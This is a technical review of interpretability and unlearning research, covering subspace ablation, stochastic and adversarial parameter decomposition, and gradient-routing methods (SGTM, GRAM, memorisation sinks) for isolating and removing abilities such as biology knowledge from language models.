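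Each level includes the one before it. The third is needed if, for example, neuron 1 is m + c and neuron 2 is c, where m is motion and c is colour, and the next layer gets the motion by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1. The directions for motion and colour are then only 45 degrees apart, so no rotation makes it possible to delete each function without disturbing the other. The linear map (neuron 1 − neuron 2, neuron 2) makes this possible because its output is (m, c).

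For networks with well-defined tasks, Saha and colleagues train Q so that z_A alone is enough to solve task A and z_B alone is enough to solve task B:

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg

Here f_A and f_B are simple linear readouts, y_A and y_B are the right answers, and L_reg keeps Q within the permitted kind of matrix. This loss does not penalise z_A for also containing information about task B. But every 100 rounds of training, they estimated how much each ablation damaged its intended task, and they kept the version of Q whose ablations did the most damage. This selection criterion was therefore close to the final test, though they computed the final scores on new trials.

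The final score, the double-dissociation index (DDI), compares the drop in accuracy that each ablation causes on its own task (the intended drop) with the drop it causes on the other task (the unintended drop). The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended drop, or zero if that is negative. It is therefore high only when both ablations reduce accuracy much more on their own task than on the other.

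### Recurrent networks

The strongest results come from recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons to above 95% accuracy on each of 11 tasks from neuroscience. They then tried to separate two tasks with nothing in common. One requires a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires a response in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli.

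Some of the networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues compared how much each neuron's activity varied during each task. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied mainly with one task, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had seen the same difference and concluded that tanh networks have no modular structure.

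| How the two parts were chosen | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by how their activity varied | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering found by training | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, ablating the neurons that favoured one task harmed the other so much that the index was zero. Choosing the neurons better hardly helped, but with a rotation Saha and colleagues found parts they could ablate separately. Every rotation is a linear map, yet the softplus networks scored slightly lower with a linear map than with a rotation, so the search does not always find the best Q.

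A second experiment used ten tanh networks that received two noisy numbers at each step, one for motion and one for colour. A cue indicated which one to report, and the networks were right about 87% of the time. Reordering and rotating gave an index near zero for every size of subspace from 2 to 50 dimensions. With a linear map, ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8%, which is close to guessing, while accuracy on colour fell only to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. This is a fairly clean separation, since reducing both tasks to pure guessing without any side effects would give only about 0.37.

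The networks also had machinery that belonged to neither task. Ablating z_res, the part left over, lowered accuracy to about 72% on both.

Saha and colleagues compared their method with an older one that looks for the single direction that best predicts motion or colour. The older method's direction for motion accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So a researcher can read information from a direction that the network does not depend on.

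### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks, although their abstract says that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, "dissociate under subspace ablation". The vision and language results come from correlations and nearest-neighbour searches, which measure what information a subspace contains. In their discussion, they call it a natural next step to remove the content subspace and test whether a model loses object recognition but can still judge texture.

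For the vision models, they repainted 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, giving 640,000 images. They trained Q to place versions of the same scene close together in the content subspace, and scenes in the same style close together in the style subspace. They tested it on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each test image, they counted how many of its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its style. They then took the ratio of the count in the style subspace to the count in the content subspace, where 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the ratio was 1.1 with reordering, 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3.

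Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNets' ratios stayed close to 1 even with a linear map. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets store style in a form that linear maps cannot easily separate. ResNets were also among the classifiers that Pan and Rajan, and Ngo and colleagues, tried to divide up, so looking for directions instead of neurons does not always help.

In the language models, the aim was to separate a sentence's meaning from its grammar. Reordering neurons did not separate the two in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. With a linear map, the semantic subspace found sentences with matching grammar only about 5% as often as the syntactic subspace did, and the syntactic subspace found paraphrases about 21% as often as the semantic subspace did. Paraphrases are easier to match because they often share words, while the sentences with the same grammar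 shared very few.

These searches show that a linear map can separate the two kinds of information. But given the result with the single motion direction, they are weak evidence that deleting a subspace would remove one of the model's abilities and preserve the other.

### Could the search create the separation?

A matrix with hundreds of rows and columns gives the search so much freedom that it could perhaps split any network in two. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to rule this out. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they tried 100 random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching as the trained one. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, against 0.261 for the trained maps. Retraining the maps on shuffled answers gave an average of 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin-Base brought its ratios down to about 1.

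They also tried to separate functions that ought to be inseparable. Anything that identifies the exact content of an image of a handwritten 7 also reveals that it is a 7, so no subspace can hold the content without the class. The method correctly failed to separate the two. In the recurrent networks, they paired the task of reporting the stronger of two stimuli with each of two variants, one with a delay between the stimuli and the other with a second set of stimuli to ignore. The best index for either pair, under any setting, was 0.052.

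These controls make it unlikely that the separation in the recurrent networks is an artifact of the search. They also reveal a limit of the method, which separated two unrelated tasks but could not separate related ones. People who want to edit a model or remove something from it often care most about related functions. For example, a developer might want to delete a model's knowledge of nerve agents but keep its knowledge of pesticides.

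The method also has practical limits. Some of the trained vision maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, although the separation did not depend on this stretching. Saha and colleagues tested only pairs of functions and leave open whether the method works for more than two. They also had to name both functions and supply labelled examples before the search, so the method cannot reveal an ability that nobody suspected.

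### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition needs no such labels. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into pieces that add up to the original weights. The basic piece, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix UVᵀ, where U and V are lists of numbers. V determines which pattern of inputs the piece responds to, and U determines how much the piece adds to each output.

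The output weights of the toy classifier for cats, dogs and trucks split into four such pieces:

- fur: adds 2 to the cat logit and 2 to the dog logit
- whiskers: adds 2 to the cat logit
- snout: adds 2 to the dog logit
- wheels: adds 3 to the truck logit

On a cat image, the snout and wheel detectors are at zero, so deleting all or part of their pieces changes nothing. The fur and whisker pieces must be kept. In this example each piece reads from one neuron, but U and V can each spread over any number of neurons. A matrix can also have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

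There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum of pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list four requirements for a good one:

- Parameter-faithful: the pieces add up to the network's weights.
- Minimal: as few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
- Mechanistically faithful: any set of pieces that includes the ones that matter gives the original output.
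- Simple: each piece contains as little machinery as possible.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet, and a thought experiment in the paper shows why it is needed. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for every training example, designed to produce the right output for that example alone, and adds one last piece to make the total correct. Each example's piece reproduces its output perfectly, but the pieces are just a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works. The third requirement rules them out because switching on the pieces made for other examples would ruin the output.

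The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD needed a great deal of memory because each piece was as large as the whole network. APD used gradients to estimate which pieces mattered for an input, and such estimates are often poor. It then kept the k highest-scoring pieces, so the user had to choose k in advance without knowing how many the network used. A related method, local loss landscape decomposition, looks for a small set of directions in weight space that can together reconstruct the gradients from individual examples.

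### Deleting pieces at random

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the method introduced in the 2025 paper, replaces APD's estimates with deletion. For each piece, a small extra network called a causal-importance function looks at how strongly the piece responds to an input and predicts a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece always stays at full strength. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so SPD may delete the piece, keep it or weaken it. Training rewards the masked network for giving the original output, and a penalty on g favours treating pieces as unimportant. The penalty pushes every g down, and the errors that result push g back up for the pieces the network needs.

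Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on tiny networks whose inner workings they mostly knew. One network squeezed five features into two dimensions. SPD had 20 pieces available and used five, one for each feature, all pointing in the right direction. APD had found pieces that were about 10% too small. When they inserted a 2 × 2 matrix that passes its input on unchanged, SPD used two more pieces, the fewest that can add up to that matrix. APD failed on this modified network.

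Another network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. SPD divided the weights going into the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function. Each piece was spread over many neurons, so these modules clearly do not line up with neurons. But SPD found that the weights coming out of the neurons formed a single block of 50 pieces, which the network used together for every function. APD had split those same output weights into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen k. However, they did not know the right answer beforehand, and the disagreement between two methods with the same aims is a reason for caution.

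### Searching for the worst deletions

Random deletions test the average case, which can hide serious faults. For example, half of 1,000 supposedly unimportant pieces might each raise a logit by 0.1, while the other half each lower it by 0.1. Deleting all of them changes nothing because their effects cancel out, and random masks typically change the logit by about 0.9. But deleting only the pieces that lower the logit raises it by 50, and random sampling would almost never select that combination.

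Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in the 2026 paper, therefore adds an optimisation algorithm that adjusts r for all the pieces to make the masked network's output differ as much as possible from the original's. Training then changes the pieces and their importance values to reduce that difference. The algorithm can't mask a piece with an importance of 1, so it tests only the pieces rated unimportant.

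An unlimited search would be too strict. In a network with superposition, many idle mechanisms each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. As in the example with 1,000 pieces, an unlimited search could keep only the noise that pushes one way, and VPD would then have to count every idle mechanism as important. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they limit the search to one set of masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find faults that recur across texts. They say they do not yet know how much robustness is enough.

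VPD also adds a penalty for pieces that matter too often. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one rank-one piece, for instance if one uses positive inputs and the other negative inputs. The penalty is larger for one piece that matters half of the time than for two pieces combined that each matter a quarter of the time, so it favours splitting the mechanisms into separate pieces.

### A four-layer language model

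Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on ordinary text. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces. On average, 205 of these 10,000, or 2.1%, mattered for any one token.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of pieces. Cross-entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of the original training the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

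| Pieces kept | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces in full, others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With only the important pieces, the model performed as well as the original had after about an eighth of its training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found for another method was 10%, from replacing a single layer of GPT-4. The models are too different for a close comparison, but VPD does well against that figure. It still leaves out much of what an auditor would need for a complete account of the model.

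The gap is larger in the adversarial test, which searches for the worst masks. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Deleting some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore severely damages the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are wide layers trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few of their units at a time. With each method's normal training, VPD raised the cross-entropy less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's activations. When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, the best ones beat VPD. One set raised the cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

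During training, each transcoder in that set had received the original model's activations. When transcoders trained this way instead received activations already altered by the transcoders before them, the increase was between 2.9 and 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under every arrangement. Transcoders trained on altered activations also failed when they received the original ones, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. These results favour VPD on faithfulness, even though it is not always the more accurate method.

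VPD is also less sensitive than transcoders to the number of parts a researcher allows. Larger transcoders tend to divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. Of the features in a small set of transcoders, 57% had more than one match in a larger set, compared with 2.7% for VPD. The number of parts VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available rose eightfold.

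### Attention across several heads

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query and a key for every token, then moves information to each token from earlier tokens whose keys match its query. Researchers have usually treated the head as the natural unit to study. In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so by the usual criteria it would be the "previous-token head".

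VPD attributed this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both spread over several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Deleting any other query piece had no visible effect. The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words, to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. A behaviour can therefore be spread over several heads, and different behaviours can share a head or even a single piece.

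Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". This piece matters mainly when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "there is", where it matches one of two key pieces for those words. The detector targets only these two words, but it is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Pieces smaller than a class

Most of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues describe have functions of about this scope. One responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to words for dates and directions. Others still respond to more than one subject, such as women's names and some scientific text. To find larger units, the team wrote an algorithm that groups pieces the model tends to use at the same time. They rarely used it, because they found most single pieces easy enough to interpret, and it cannot yet recognise a mechanism whose parts act at different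 tokens.

The method has other limits for auditing. The causal-importance function is itself an eight-layer transformer with about 540 million weights, judging by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Repeated runs also find different pieces. When the team matched each piece in one run with the most similar piece in another, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match and untrained pieces scored 0.01. They suggest that several decompositions may be equally faithful. They also have no general measure of how simple a piece is, and their diagrams show how strongly pieces influence one another but not the functions that connect them. They did change one of the model's habits by editing a single piece by hand, but they chose that case because it looked easy.

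In a language model, the nearest equivalent to a class is a next token. Bushnaq and colleagues studied one such token, "her", which the model gives a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They first looked for the fewest pieces that could produce this answer, without any adversarial test, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. On their own, these six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does. But they are hard to call the module for "her", because the probability fell below 0.0005 under the worst masks an adversarial search found for the remaining pieces.

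With the adversarial test included, Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 pieces, and the worst masks then lowered the probability only to 0.443. The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but many of the others suppress competing words. They argue that the same problem probably affects most studies that learn masks without an adversarial test, including those by Csordás and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

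The team found 160 pieces that the model uses to predict "his" after "The prince lost", and 95 of them were also among the 150 it uses to predict "her" after "The princess lost". By the measure used for the cat and dog modules, the overlap is 95/215, or 0.44. Deleting all the pieces for "her" would therefore delete more than half of the pieces for "his".

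## The view that modules must be built in during training so that they can be removed

Ordinary training does not discourage the kind of sharing that Bushnaq and colleagues found between "her" and "his". Some researchers therefore think that developers who may want to remove an ability later should decide before training where the network will store it.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue that people can make a network safer without understanding all of it. Controlling a few abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, might be enough, and a developer who chose where that knowledge goes doesn't have to search for it afterwards. Removing neurons after ordinary training has worked poorly, since the models can quickly relearn what they lost. Cloud and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to identify exactly which part of a trained network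 performs a task.

Ngo et al. and Caso et al. also shaped networks during training, but they wanted a module for every class. Gradient routing and its successors usually reserve a small part of the network for one or a few abilities and train the rest almost normally. The developer must name these abilities in advance, unlike in methods that train a network to form clusters without labels.

### Masking the backward pass

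Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's answer, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients layer by layer from the output back to the input. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and masks parts of the backward pass, with a different mask for each kind of data. In code, it replaces an activation a with

a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where m is the mask and stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant when the algorithm computes gradients. The two terms always add up to a, so the network's answer stays the same. If m is 1, the weights that produced the activation learn from the example as usual. If m is 0, they learn nothing from it through this activation.

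To store Spanish in ten chosen neurons, for example, a developer would set m to 1 for those neurons and to 0 for the other neurons in their layer whenever the text is Spanish. All the neurons would still help process every sentence in either language.

### Separating handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the encoding, and then reconstructs the image from it. Their encoding had 32 numbers, and the images were handwritten digits. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the encoding and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty that kept the numbers in the encoding small. To check the split, they trained another decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on 5 to 9 and 0.32 on 0 to 4, for which it drew almost the same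 image every time.

Neither routing nor leaving out data could separate the digits without the penalty. When Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on the digits 5 to 9, with no routing and no penalty, its encoding still held enough information to reconstruct the digits 0 to 4 with an error of 0.08, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. With a penalty, the error on the unseen digits rose to 0.27. Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it requires a specific set-up and heavy regularisation.

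They also split the encoding into ten parts, one for each digit. In a CIFAR-100 classifier, they routed 50 classes to one half of a ResNet's final channels and the other 50 to the other half. The classes separated, but accuracy dropped considerably, and quick checks suggested that the routing, rather than the penalty, caused the drop.

### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned routing into a three-step removal procedure for language models. They add new neurons to some layers, route the forget set to these neurons during training, and then ablate them. A few steps of training on the retain set repair some of the damage.

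The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter transformer trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about 20% of the stories. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers. When training on the forget set, they weakened or reversed learning in those layers' original neurons, by an amount that depended on the word. This effect was strongest for "tree", which appeared only in the forget set, weaker for "bird", and absent for "the".

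When every forget story had a label, data filtering (training a new model without the forget set) was the most durable method. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on the forget set, produced the highest loss on forest stories at first, but retraining on 64 of those stories undid most of its effect. When some forget stories had no label and stayed in the retain set, expand-route-ablate removed more than filtering, both before and after retraining.

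The ablated model also performed worse on other stories. In a story about a kind girl, it wrote of "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained without forest stories wrote fluently about an oak called Bob who goes to a shop to buy thread, while the ablated model continued with "So one day it got a yummy." Part of the rise in loss on forest stories is therefore due to general damage. After correcting for this, Cloud and colleagues found that their method was about as durable as RMU when all the labels were present.

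A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed just 20 words and word fragments about virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". Ablation at first raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts related to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it did more harm to the abilities it was supposed to spare. After 32 steps of repair on web text and some retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology texts but only 0.03 higher on web text. Leaving the 20 routed terms out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in the biology texts.

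### Absorption

The likely reason is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved part of the network has begun to specialise, it also helps process similar unlabelled data. This reduces the error on that data, leaving the rest of the network less to learn.

Suppose a model predicts a number as f + r, where f is a weight in the reserved part and r is a weight in the rest. Both start at zero, and the right answer for every forget example is 1. Half of these examples are labelled as such. A labelled example updates only f, while an unlabelled one updates both weights by the same amount. So f grows twice as fast as r, and learning stops when f is 2/3 and r is 1/3. Deleting f removes two-thirds of the ability, even though only half of the examples were labelled. If a filter discarded the labelled half instead, training on the remaining examples would raise r to 1.

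Absorption requires the reserved part to be active when unlabelled data arrives. In DEMix, an older modular design, each kind of data has its own expert in every layer, and no other expert processes it. Unlabelled forget examples go through the retain expert, so that expert has to learn the whole answer by itself. When Cloud and colleagues deleted DEMix's forget expert, the model became better at predicting forest stories, except when all of those stories had been labelled.

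Routing one word to a module can also bring in related words. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in the running total that passes from block to block. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". This helps a developer who wants to remove a broad subject using only a few labels, but the labels don't determine exactly what the module contains.

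### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in two ways and called the result selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every transformer block, and they treat training text according to its label:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
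| Labelled forget | normal | gradients for the general weights set to zero | reserved |
| Labelled retain | reserved weights set to zero | normal | general |
| Unlabelled | normal | normal | both |

The first change is to mask the gradients of weights instead of activations. Masking an activation's gradient also blocks the error signal to earlier layers, which disrupts learning there. It doesn't protect the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards, so forget data can still change them. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the general weights. The second change is to switch off the reserved weights for text in the retain set, so that the model learns to work without them.

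In the first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the labels of some Spanish stories hidden, and then tried to remove the Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after ablation it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the second figure to the first, called leakage, was about 0.007 here, whereas filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

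Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They gave a trained model Spanish text without any masking and measured how strongly the text would change each group of weights. The reserved weights received larger updates relative to their size than the general weights did, as expected if absorption occurs. But the general weights received almost as large updates from Spanish as from English. The researchers suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size.

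### Removing biology

English and Spanish have few words in common, so they are fairly easy to separate. A harder test was to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, and other articles also contained some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

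The results are given as a compute penalty, where a penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less compute. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

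The filters have negative penalties on other subjects because filtering freed compute for training on more articles about those subjects. Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's penalty on other subjects sometimes as 5% and sometimes as 6%. Neither figure includes the much larger harm to medicine, chemistry and the environment. The weak filter removed nearly as much biology as SGTM and did far less damage to those three subjects. However, when Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints with equal loss on those subjects, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than the weak filter.

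SGTM was also hard to reverse by retraining. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. The RMU model needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and SGTM 92 million each. The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would need about two-thirds of that amount to reverse SGTM. A weakly filtered model that matched SGTM on general text took about as long to relearn biology. In that comparison SGTM recovered faster at first, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

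The reserved part held little biology. The model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before ablation, so most of the effect came from never learning the subject well. That may be fine if the goal is only removal, but it means the reserved part was hardly a biology module. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version with a larger reserved part, in which training on biology could update some of the shared weights. Its penalty on biology was 30% before ablation and 88% afterwards. This version comes closer to a removable module, but it removed less biology than either filter.

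### Several modules in one model

A developer might want one version of a model with virology knowledge for vetted scientists and another without it for the public. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to try to get all the versions from one run.

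GRAM adds small auxiliary MLPs, one for each restricted subject, beside the main MLP in every block. If h is the input to this layer, E₁ is the main MLP and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules, the output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, switching them on and off gives 16 versions of the model.

On virology text, for instance, the model uses its core (the main MLPs and everything else outside the modules) together with the virology module. Training on this text always updates the module but updates the core only with a set probability (0.5 in the largest dual-use test). Training on general text always updates the core and, with another set probability (0.2 in that test), also activates and updates a randomly chosen module. This prepares the core to work both with and without the modules.

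Roland and colleagues measure performance by the compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. If the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and GRAM's final loss on virology equals the ordinary model's loss at step 60,000, GRAM's ratio for virology is 0.6. A good method makes the ratio low for subjects that should be removed and keeps it near 1 for the rest.

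The ratio for a removed subject can stay well above zero even when removal works, because general text teaches much of the language that every subject uses. In a test on children's stories with four removable topics, models that had never seen a topic still scored 0.78 on it:

| Method | General stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
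| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set, and fine-tuning on 128 stories from each topic almost completely reversed its effect. DEMix did badly on all topics, so its low scores on the removed ones don't show that removal worked. It has no shared MLP trained on all the data, so each expert had to learn basic English separately, some of them from very few stories.

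The dual-use test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, both before and after Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM needed only one training run, with the same compute as an ordinary run, while filtering needed five.

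Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and for both methods the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language that also help with the removed subjects, while large models learn more that is specific to each subject. Larger models were also more resistant to fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data stayed fixed while the training data grew. They trained the 5-billion-parameter model only once, and its score on the kept subject was unexpectedly high. They attribute the high score to a change in how they accumulated gradients, but did not repeat the run with adjusted settings.

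### Where low-rank adapters do equally well

A simpler method, which uses low-rank adapters, did as well as GRAM in many of these tests. A low-rank adapter is a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, so a model can learn something new by training relatively few numbers. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only and then trained one adapter for each restricted subject. With complete labels and one subject switched on at a time, the adapters matched GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test and at the larger sizes. The team also tried GRAM with adapters and the simpler method with small MLPs, and found that the results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the type of module.

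Switching on all four of GRAM's modules left its performance on virology unchanged, even though it had never trained with all of them active. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, and the model became worse at every subject.

Missing labels made a bigger difference. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half of the labels from the training data of 400-million-parameter models. With all the restricted subjects switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on them, while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. Adapters have the same weakness as filtering because the frozen model underneath them has already learned from the unlabelled virology papers. GRAM keeps all its modules active on unlabelled text, which allows absorption. On general text, it scored slightly lower than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

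This is strong evidence that routing works when labels are poor, but it comes from a modified version of GRAM whose modules had to be much smaller than in the main test. Roland and colleagues scored the model only with all the modules off, so the result shows that removal worked, but not that turning a module on would restore the model's knowledge of its subject. They also leave open whether absorption explains the result.

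### When the rest of the network depends on the module

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried forced separation to stop language models from memorising texts that occur many times in the training data, and ran into two problems. They trained a model on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. Gradients from the repeated stories could change only a set of memorisation neurons, and gradients from the others could change only the general neurons.

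The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and was clearly worse at predicting new stories, even with all its neurons intact. Deleting the memorisation neurons made it even worse, and the damage from deleting them grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the general neurons had adapted to the presence of the memorisation neurons.

The model with the two weights f and r illustrates this. Suppose the right answer is 1 for both ordinary and repeated stories, because both require the same knowledge of English. Repeated stories update only f and ordinary stories update only r, but both weights contribute to every prediction. If the two kinds of story are equally common, learning stops when f and r are both 1/2. Deleting f then halves the model's general ability. Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result: in a simple linear network, deleting the memorisation neuron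 does not restore the network that training without the memorised example would have produced.

These findings apply less directly to the removal of a subject such as virology. The repeated stories were the same kind of text as all the others, so the general neurons missed useful training in English, whereas virology papers contain more subject-specific material. Ghosal and colleagues also split all the data strictly in two, so no MLP neuron learned from all of it. SGTM lets unlabelled text update all the weights, and in the Wikipedia test this text included 90% of the non-biology articles. It also sets f to zero for text labelled as retain, so r must reach 1 without f.

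Even so, both problems show up in GRAM when Roland and colleagues change its settings. In the children's stories test, they varied how often the core learned from the restricted topics. Going from never to always raised GRAM's score from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, from 0.88 to 1.04 on the kept topic, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. Sharing therefore improved all three scores, including the one for the removed topics, which was supposed to stay low. They also varied how often a module was active on general stories. When one was always active, switching off all the modules lowered the general score to 0.79, compared with 0.98 when the core had trained alone on those stories. Developers can limit both problems with moderate settings, but they have to accept a compromise.

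Ghosal and colleagues instead train a set of shared neurons on all texts, while each text also switches on its own selection from a pool of memorisation neurons. Later texts tend to overwrite memorised details in the shared neurons, but they disturb each selection less often, so the details accumulate there. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, without making the models worse at new stories. The method requires repeated texts to be recognised, but it still worked with errors in about 10% of cases. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could extract the memorised text.

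Their solution may not work for whole subjects. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology with a version of SGTM much like that solution, the trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge was worse than with either filter.

### A stronger form of filtering

When labels are complete, filtering the training data removes an ability at least as durably as routing. Routing does better when labels are missing, and it can give a developer both the full and the restricted versions of a model from a single training run. But the filters in these comparisons were fairly crude, since Cloud and colleagues discarded whole stories, Shilov and colleagues whole articles, and Roland and colleagues whole datasets.

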